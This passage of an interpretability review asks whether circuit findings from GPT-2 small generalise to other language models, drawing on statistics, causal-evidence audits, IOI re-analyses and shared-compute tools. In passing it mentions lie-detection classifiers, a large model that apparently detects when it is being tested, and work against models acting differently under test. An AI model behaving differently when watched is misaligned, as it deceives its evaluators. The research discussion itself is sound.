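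Researchers can also overestimate how much a circuit explains within one model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made variants of several tasks, for example by using three people in the IOI sentences. It searched for a circuit for each variant separately, then tested whether that circuit explained the model's behaviour on the others. In all three models tested, there were pairs of IOI variants where neither circuit explained the behaviour on the other variant, but no such pairs of arithmetic variants. The circuits in these pairs seem to be partly different rather than entirely separate, because their most important connections had a typical overlap of 0.45 (1 would mean identical), compared with about 0.55 for other pairs. Someone who studied only one kind of IOI sentence could still be wrong about how the same model handles other kinds.

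### If researchers could draw models at random

Suppose researchers could draw models at random from a well-defined population and test each one for a mechanism. If a share $p$ of the population has it, the chance that all $n$ models in the sample have it is $p^n$. When all $n$ do, the researchers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any share that would make this result less than 5% likely. That leaves

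$$p \geq 0.05^{1/n}.$$

One model gives a lower bound of only 5%. Four models give 47%, and twenty give 86%.

These figures assume that each model is independent evidence, but language models resemble each other. They have similar architectures, their training data includes overlapping web text, and some are built from others. Medical researchers have the same problem when they survey several patients from each doctor's practice. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* points out that if all the patients in a practice were identical, there would be no reason to measure more than one.

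The usual correction, which *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives for students taught in groups, divides the sample size by $1 + \rho(m-1)$. Here $m$ is the size of the group and $\rho$ is the correlation between its members. If four models form one group with a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of models is

$$\frac{4}{1 + 3 \times 0.5} = 1.6,$$

and the lower bound falls to $0.05^{1/1.6} \approx 15\%$.

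| Models tested, all with the mechanism | Lower bound if independent | Effective number at correlation 0.5 | Lower bound at correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 4 | 47% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 20 | 86% | 1.9 | 21% |

With this correlation, the effective number never reaches two, however many similar models researchers add. The last column is approximate because the correction was designed for averages, not for runs of successes. The beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no results, also gives 15% for four models but about 33% for twenty.

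The lower bound depends heavily on whether the models are independent. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all 13 chat models they tested. If those models were independent samples, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of chat models with such a direction would be 79%. But only four developers made them, and if each developer's models were interchangeable in this respect, they would count as four samples and the bound would be 47%.

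The correlation of 0.5 is invented for illustration, and the true value probably varies from one mechanism to another. A more serious problem is that the models aren't a random sample. Developers release them for commercial or scientific reasons, as Trott points out, and researchers then choose the convenient ones. If those models are unusual, testing more of them doesn't help. The model in which researchers discovered the mechanism also shouldn't count as a test, because if it had lacked that mechanism, they would have reported a different one. So a mechanism discovered in GPT-2 small and then found in three other models has passed three tests, not four.

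The calculation works much better for random seeds, because the population is clearly defined as all the models that one training recipe could produce, and each new seed is close to a random draw from it. If a mechanism appears in all nine seeds of Pythia-160M, at least 72% of such runs should produce it. If it appeared in all 25 copies of BERT that Sellam and colleagues trained, the bound would be 89%. But testing more seeds of Pythia provides no direct evidence about Llama.

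### Knowing why a mechanism arises

Researchers who know why training produces a mechanism can expect to find it wherever the same conditions hold, even if they have examined only a few models. Similarly, a chemist doesn't need to test hundreds of pure copper samples to learn the metal's melting point, because whatever fixes it is the same in all of them.

Induction heads are the best case for this argument. Trott observes that they work directly on tokens rather than on a category people invented, and that they help with the model's training task. Almost any large collection of text repeats names and phrases, so a model that can continue a repetition makes better predictions. The explanation also implies that standard one-layer models should lack these heads, and Olsson and colleagues found that they do. A successful prediction of this kind supports the general claim more than finding induction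 heads in another ten similar models would.

The argument weakens as the claim becomes more specific. Training rewards a model for predicting "Mary" instead of "John", whatever computation produces the prediction. It doesn't specifically reward the three steps that Wang and colleagues described, let alone the 26 heads they identified.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* measured how much the computation can vary between networks with the same behaviour. It used 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Each had six internal units and had learned to classify the number of 1s so far as odd or even with perfect accuracy. The paper then looked for the smallest set of units in each network that carried the answer. To test a set, it copied those units' activations from a run on another sequence. The set qualified if the network then gave the answer for that other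 sequence more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten networks, three in 19 and four in one.

On IOI, the same kind of test found that GPT-2 small needs three attention heads, while each of five retrained copies needs only two. The random seed may not be the cause, because the copies also learned from different web text than GPT-2 small did and scale their attention scores differently. The five copies, which differ from each other only in seed, all need two heads at the 90% threshold. Their counts differ only at the 95% threshold, where some need two and others three. A small change in how well the best pair of heads works can move it above or below a threshold, so a difference of one head doesn't necessarily mean the models use different methods.

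Larger models varied in a similar way. Three sizes of one model family could name a country's capital with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the version with 1.5 billion parameters needed two attention heads to do it, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion needed three. So if training rewards a behaviour, we have reason to expect some mechanism for it, but not one of a particular size. Rivière and Trott compare their results from different random seeds with a finding from neuroscience that circuits with almost indistinguishable activity can have different underlying properties.

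A model also may not learn what training rewards, as Pythia-70M's failure to learn IOI shows. And once researchers have found a mechanism, they can easily think of a reason why training would favour it. That reason is good evidence only if it predicts something they haven't already seen, such as that a certain kind of model will lack the mechanism.

Larger models may be more alike. Trott cites the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which predicts that models represent the world in more similar ways as they grow and learn from more data. If it is right, and if similar representations lead to similar mechanisms, a result from one large model would be a better guide to other large models than a result from GPT-2 small. Sharkey and colleagues consider the broader question of whether different networks learn similar features and circuits to be open, and argue that researchers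 could test this better by comparing transformers with other types of network.

### The ladder of evidence

A claim about a single model can also go beyond its evidence. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal evidence. They illustrate the rungs with refusal.

Association is the weakest kind of evidence. If a simple classifier can predict from a layer's activations whether the model is about to refuse, then the layer contains information about refusal, but the model might not use it.

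The middle rung is intervention. Researchers change an activation $h$ to a new value $\tilde h$ and compare

$$p(\text{refusal} \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \quad \text{with} \quad p(\text{refusal}).$$

If the model's refusals differ after this activation is changed, the activation affects refusal on the tested prompts. Other parts of the model might also control refusal, and the effect might disappear on new prompts written to get around the model's safety training.

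Counterfactual questions are on the top rung. An example is whether a model that complied with a particular harmful request would have refused if a certain activation had been different. The answer depends on what else is assumed to stay the same. Researchers can rerun a neural network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas doctors can't give the same patient a different treatment at the same moment. Joshi and colleagues leave open when such a rerun answers the counterfactual question.

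Evidence from one rung of the causal ladder doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. But all three rungs can describe a single model, so even perfect counterfactual evidence about GPT-2 small doesn't establish that other models work the same way.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues also tested how often papers claim more than their methods support. They took 186 claims from 50 papers published between 2021 and 2026, and rated each claim by the rung its method could reach and the rung its wording implied. Activation patching, for example, counted as intervention. For wording, "correlates with" was on the lowest rung, "mediates" on the middle one, and "encodes" or "the circuit" on the top one. A claim had a gap if its wording was on a higher rung than its method.

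Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% had a gap, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 63%. Most of those claims were one rung too high, and 12.4% of all the claims were two rungs too high. The rate was almost the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain the gaps. Papers on circuit discovery had the highest average rate, at 64%.

The raters were AI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main ratings under human oversight, and then seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, rated every claim using identical instructions. The share of claims in which they found gaps ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found gaps in only 42% of claims this time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the seven models was 0.66 for the methods and 0.56 for the wording. Joshi and colleagues had set a target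 of more than 0.6 in advance, which the wording ratings missed. Fewer than half of the claims received the same judgment from all seven models on whether there was a gap.

The audit's result also depends heavily on how one reads ordinary scientific language. "The circuit" can mean the only circuit or the one the paper has been discussing. When Joshi and colleagues stopped counting gaps that came only from such conventional wording, the rate fell to 47%. The audit also treated a claim that a model "may encode" something as if the paper had said "encodes". It put "encodes" on the top rung, although the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of an associational claim. By the checklist's standard, many of the gaps would disappear. The audit is good evidence that the field uses causal words loosely, but it doesn't show that half the findings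 are wrong, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it that way.

It also doesn't measure how often papers generalise too far from one model to others. Suppose a paper ablates some heads in GPT-2 small and writes that "ablating these heads impairs IOI in language models". Both the method and the wording are on the middle rung, so there is no gap between them, even though the claim covers thousands of models that nobody tested. Joshi and colleagues mention that papers often extend results beyond the kind of data they tested, but don't count how often. Under their checklist, though, authors should state what a finding applies to, "and not beyond", with GPT-2 small and English subject-verb agreement given as an example.

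### How to word a finding

The same result can support a narrow claim well and a broad one badly. The table goes from the narrowest wording to the broadest.

| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "In this checkpoint of Pythia-160M, on sentences like these" | An intervention tested on a fresh sample of such sentences |
| "In this checkpoint, for this task" | The same circuit explains the model's behaviour on varied forms of the task |
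| "In Pythia-160M" | The mechanism appears in several seeds |
| "In Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters" | Tests at several sizes across the range, preferably with more than one seed |
| "In chat models from 2 to 70 billion parameters" | Tests on models from several developers, counting models built from one another as related, with any failures reported |
| "In transformers" | An explanation of why the architecture and training produce the mechanism, correct predictions of where it is absent, and tests on deliberately different designs |

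If researchers try many sets of attention heads on the same prompts and report the best, a set can pass by luck. *Same behavior, different mechanism* simulated this for six GPT-2 models, with the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true score, so any pass was an error. At least one set passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The paper's own procedure keeps such errors below 5% by testing new prompts until the evidence is strong enough. It confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Its guarantees cover new prompts of the same kind in the same model, not other models.

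The three-step algorithm for IOI comes close to supporting the fourth wording, but Tigges and colleagues didn't repeat the analysis across seeds. The refusal direction supports the fifth wording for the kinds of harmful request that Arditi and colleagues tested. Induction heads come closest to supporting the last, but the claim should cover only transformers that process text from left to right and have at least two layers.

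Claims about different properties of the same mechanism may need to cover different sets of models. Trott's results support the claim that previous token heads form at around step 1,000 in Pythia models from 14 million to 410 million parameters, but the claim that the strongest ones are in layer 3 or 4 should be limited to Pythia-14M.

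## Should the field spread its effort over more models?

Thousands of biology laboratories study the same few animals, such as mice and fruit flies, so they can check each other's results. When two results differ, they can more easily tell whether the animals or the methods caused the difference. GPT-2 small gives interpretability researchers the same advantages. *IBCircuit* (2026), for example, introduces a new way of finding circuits and tests it mainly on GPT-2, partly to see whether it recovers circuits that earlier researchers found there.

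The best argument for having research groups study the same models is what they have learned by re-examining the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Much of it concerns faults in their own methods, which would have been hard to notice if each group had studied a different model.

### Re-examining the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues found backup name mover heads, which made it look as if the model could repair itself after an ablation. Callum McDougall and colleagues later found a head in GPT-2 small that suppresses whatever token the model is currently predicting. Ablating the name movers makes "Mary" less likely, so this head has less to suppress, which hides some of the damage. Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda found neurons in late layers that behave similarly, but concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

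Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one. A single ablation can't show whether a backup component switches on when a signal disappears or responds in proportion to the signal all along. To find out, they asked four chat models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families) whether statements were true, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the strength $\lambda$ of those neurons' signal from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the value for the paired statement). For most of the later components they tested, the contribution to the answer was close to a straight line:

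$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Suppose $\text{own}_r = 2$ and $\gamma_r = -2$. The component contributes 0 in a normal run and 2 when the signal is ablated. Someone who only ablated the signal would conclude that the component had switched on, although its rule never changed.

Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative, as in this example. In the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the experiment could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes, but the other three remain unexplained. The tests on the larger models also covered only one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights favour or suppress words about truth. Still, an oddity in GPT-2 small led to a precise hypothesis that researchers could test in four other model families.

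Repeated study also showed how much a circuit's score depends on the way researchers measure it. Joseph Miller and colleagues made this point in 2024, and *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for the original 26 heads. On a scale where 1 matches the whole model's average preference for the right name, the circuit scores 0.96 when researchers replace the other heads' outputs with averages, but 0.64 when they use outputs from another sentence. The model's accuracy also depends on the test, and was 79.7% in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* but 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' study.

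Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the circuit makes the same mistakes as the model. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 sentences. The circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but reproduced only 15% of the model's errors. Because errors are so rare, a circuit can miss most of them and still have a high average score.

To find what was missing, they added 63 combinations of an attention head and a token position to the circuit. On 26,000 new sentences, the larger circuit reproduced 75% of the errors, up from 14%, and its agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.4 percentage points. Circuits with similar but random additions typically reproduced 29% of the errors.

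The object being given was one influence on these errors. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the information about a word such as "bone" with information about "snack", the circuit gave the right name in 107 of the 137 sentences whose errors it had newly reproduced. The original three-step account gives the object no role, so it is a better description of how GPT-2 small usually succeeds than of everything that affects the answer.

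### 15,840 analyses of one task

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts with the same model and the same software would reach the same conclusion. The question has legal relevance because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and varied seven choices, using only options from published implementations. The choices were how to rank connections, how to ablate them, where the replacement values come from, how to score the circuit, how strict a threshold to use, which version of the prompts to use and which random sample of them to draw. Some ablation methods need no replacement data, so those two choices make 22 combinations. One of the seven ranking methods crashed, which left

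$$6 \times 22 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 5 = 15{,}840$$

analyses of IOI in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where the important components are (early, middle or late layers) and how many there are. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the chance that two of them lead to different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

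The statements differed in 73.2% of pairs of circuits. The most common statement, drawn from 41% of the circuits, attributed the behaviour to many components in early layers. The next most common, drawn from 28%, attributed it to a few components in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections. Agreeing on how to score circuits reduced the disagreement more than agreeing on any other single choice, but the statements still differed in 59.4% of pairs.

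Careful analysts would disagree less than these figures suggest. A third of the circuits had only 10 connections and more than a quarter had 10,000. Almost a fifth of all pairs therefore matched a 10-connection circuit with a 10,000-connection one, and two such circuits can share at most 0.1% of their combined connections. Accuracy rose with circuit size, from 51% to 95%. The smallest circuits did little better than guessing between two names, so few researchers would publish one.

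Mahale also made a fairer comparison, between circuits of the same size and only on whether the important layers were early, middle or late. 27.1% of pairs still disagreed, compared with 38.2% for random circuits, so the methods do find something real.

If one analyst had studied GPT-2 small and the other Llama, their reports of "early layers" and "late layers" would have looked like a difference between the models. This is the strongest reason to keep studying a shared model, and it is also a reason to repeat comparisons between model families with more than one method. *What, Where, and How*, for instance, used a single method when it found code structure in early layers of a DeepSeek model and late layers of a Qwen model.

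Mahale chose GPT-2 small because earlier work on these problems had used it, and writes that "comparability is the point". The results could differ in another model. Mahale has published a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160M, but had not done so by August 2026.

### What one model can't show

All this checking has made circuit research more reliable, but it reveals little about how Llama identifies an indirect object. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) studied the IOI task in Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2. It looked in each model for a "core", a limited set of directions in the activations that carries the answer. Changing the core reversed the choice of name in all six models, which supports the idea that the models have something in common.

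GPT-2 small also behaved differently from the other five models. A simpler method, which uses only the difference between two average activations, partly reversed its answers but had almost no effect in the others. Removing the smallest core at the repeated name reduced GPT-2 small to near guessing, but the other models still did fairly well until the core at the end of the sentence was removed too. Removing more directions at the repeated name also reduced GPT-2 Medium, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 to near guessing, but not GPT-2 Large or Llama. Someone who had tested only GPT-2 small would have overestimated the simpler method and might have assumed that the answer depends on one position.

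Some behaviours don't occur in small models, so studying GPT-2 small can't explain them. *vLLM-Lens*, which introduces software for studying very large models, cites 2026 work by Read and colleagues. They found signs that Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, can tell when someone is testing it, but did not find this in smaller models.

Orgad and colleagues accept that simplified tasks and small models are useful as controlled tests, but warn that the insights may not transfer to realistic use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Neel Nanda and colleagues, argues that researchers can do valuable work without deeply understanding a model, and should measure their progress on a concrete task connected to a real safety problem. One of its examples is stopping models from acting differently when they recognise a test. On this view, researchers should choose a model to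 suit the problem, which often means a recent, capable one.

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the aim of understanding a whole network. It suggests that with good measures of interpretability, researchers could improve their methods step by step until they had a fully interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's predecessor to GPT-2. It says that Anthropic's circuit tracing gives up some rigour to work on leading models. On this view, small models are worth studying because they teach researchers what a complete explanation looks like. Nobody has a complete explanation of any language model of practical use, and if researchers can't fully explain a small model, they have little reason to trust a claim that a large one has been fully explained.

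This argument justifies working on small models, but it doesn't justify always using the same one. David Bau's reply to Nanda, *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025), doesn't justify that either. As Orgad and colleagues summarise it, Bau argues for curiosity-driven research because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. That reasoning favours variety. Bau also helped build the main public service for studying models too large for most laboratories.

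### Sharing one large model

That service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which Northeastern University runs with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Researchers use it through NNsight, a free software library. They write code that runs a prompt, changes some activations and saves the results. NNsight turns this code into a list of operations and sends it to NDIF, which already has the model in memory. NDIF inserts the operations into the model's computation and returns only the saved results. Many people can share one copy of the model because each experiment changes activations during a single run and doesn't alter the stored weights.

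Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 IOI sentences in models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Sending the experiment to NDIF added a roughly constant delay, so the remote service was faster than their own computing node for models of three billion parameters or more. Users also don't have to wait for a large model to load.

The choice of models is narrow, though. In mid-2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed Llama 3.1 8B and 70B as "hot" and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm". An earlier page, NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, also listed gpt-oss-20B and said users could load models on demand, including training checkpoints. GPU memory limits how many large models can run at once. NDIF's eight biggest GPUs have about 1,130 gigabytes in total, and the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810.

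The free service is for researchers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, although anyone can run NNsight on their own hardware. The service can't host closed models without their developers' cooperation. It could also create new default models, since a researcher who can use Llama 3.1 70B for free has a good reason to choose it over a newer model that NDIF doesn't keep loaded.

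*vLLM-Lens*, from the UK government, gives people with their own GPUs more choice of models. Its developers used 371 role-playing examples to test three classifiers that detect lies from a model's activations. The last column of the table shows the time multiplied by the number of GPUs.

| Model | Parameters | H100 GPUs | Time (min:sec) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 2 | 1:58 | 0.07 |
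| gpt-oss-120B | 120 billion | 4 | 1:56 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 16 | 3:22 | 0.9 |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 20 | 5:43 | 1.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 16 | 4:26 | 1.2 |

Testing all five families took less than five GPU-hours. For classifiers and steering, the main obstacle is therefore access to enough GPUs at once, not total computing time. Circuit research benefits less, because the software so far reads and changes only the residual stream and has no built-in way to ablate individual heads.

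Dictionaries also take less compute to train than they used to. If Vafaii and colleagues' short training runs work beyond the single layer they tested, it will be practical to study one layer in each of many models.

### Can AI agents repeat a circuit study?

Programs can already search for a circuit's components in a new model, but working out what each component does has usually taken people a lot of time. Haklay and colleagues gave this job to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic. For each component, the agent proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and revised its explanation, with about 14 tool calls on average. Its explanations often but not consistently matched the published ones, and it did no better overall than the same model working from a fixed set of results.

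The agreement is hard to interpret because Claude had memorised the IOI circuit and, when asked, could list the heads and their functions without running any experiments. It didn't rely on memory alone, since its performance fell sharply when Haklay and colleagues replaced most of the information in the experimental results with noise. But success on GPT-2 small is weak evidence that an agent could analyse an unfamiliar model.

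They also devised a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this test to score the agent's grouping of the heads from −1 to 1.

| Circuit | Random groups | Agent, average | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
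| Entity tracking, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | −0.13 | 0.17 |

The agent came close to the human researchers on Pythia-160M but did much worse on LLaMA-7B, which was the largest model and had the most heads to explain. Newer agents may well do better. The swapping test would be useful for checking them on models nobody has analysed, where they can't have memorised the answer.

### Requiring a second family

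Several groups have proposed reporting standards. Orgad and colleagues' checklist asks whether a contribution "generalizes across models and other variations of the setting". They suggest testing whether a circuit or feature transfers to another model without being rediscovered. This test is too strict for some useful findings. Arditi and colleagues had to find a new refusal direction in each chat model, but the same procedure worked in all 13.

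Other proposals aim to improve the evidence from a single model. Zhang and colleagues want papers to report separately how often a circuit matches the model's right answers and its wrong ones, at several circuit sizes. Mahale proposes that anyone who submits a circuit as evidence to a regulator should list the defensible ways to analyse it and report how many lead to the same statement. For GPT-2 small, 41% of the analyses led to the most common statement, while the loosest standard Mahale considered requires 80%.

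A rule requiring tests on a second model family would be better if it applied only to papers that make claims about language models in general. A second test would add little to a paper that sets out only to explain GPT-2 small or test a method. The rule would also need to make authors name the second family before they test it, because otherwise they could try several and report only the one that agreed with their first result. For simple circuits, the extra test would need little compute, because Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5 0.5B run on modest hardware.

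### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose researchers can afford 12 measurements of some quantity, such as how much of a model's performance depends on a given type of head. They could analyse one model in 12 ways, analyse 12 seeds of one recipe, or analyse one model from each of 12 families. If they want to estimate the average across all families, the variance of their estimate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma_F^2}{f} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{fs} + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{fsa},$$

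where $f$ is the number of families, $s$ the number of seeds in each, and $a$ the number of analyses of each model. The $\sigma^2$ terms measure how much results vary between families, seeds and analyses. The table sets all three to 1 for illustration and assumes that the method of analysis varies from one measurement to the next.

| How to spend the budget | Question it answers | Variance for a claim about all families |
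|---|---|---|
| 12 analyses of one model | Is this explanation of this model right, and does it depend on the method? | 2.08 |
| 12 seeds of one recipe | Does this way of training a model reliably produce the mechanism? | 1.17 |
| 12 families | Do models from other developers have it too? | 0.25 |

Studying more model families is the best use of the money for supporting a general claim. But if researchers use the same method on all 12 families, its errors don't average out, and the variance rises from 0.25 to 1.17, which is no better than studying 12 seeds with varied methods. Families that share data or descend from one another would also provide less evidence than 12 independent ones.

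The measurements also require different amounts of compute. Nine extra seeds of Pythia-160M are free to download. Training another would take about $6 \times (160 \times 10^6) \times (300 \times 10^9) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 800 hours on a GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations a second. Training another Llama 3.1 8B would take about 2,500 times as many operations, so for large models the realistic choice is between studying one in more depth and studying more families.

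The field can use GPT-2 small to find out which methods are reliable, then apply several of them to a few unrelated model families. Another study of IOI in GPT-2 small is worthwhile if it tests a method in a new way, as Zhang and colleagues did with the model's errors. To learn how language models in general identify indirect objects, it would be better to check the three steps in Llama, Gemma and Qwen.
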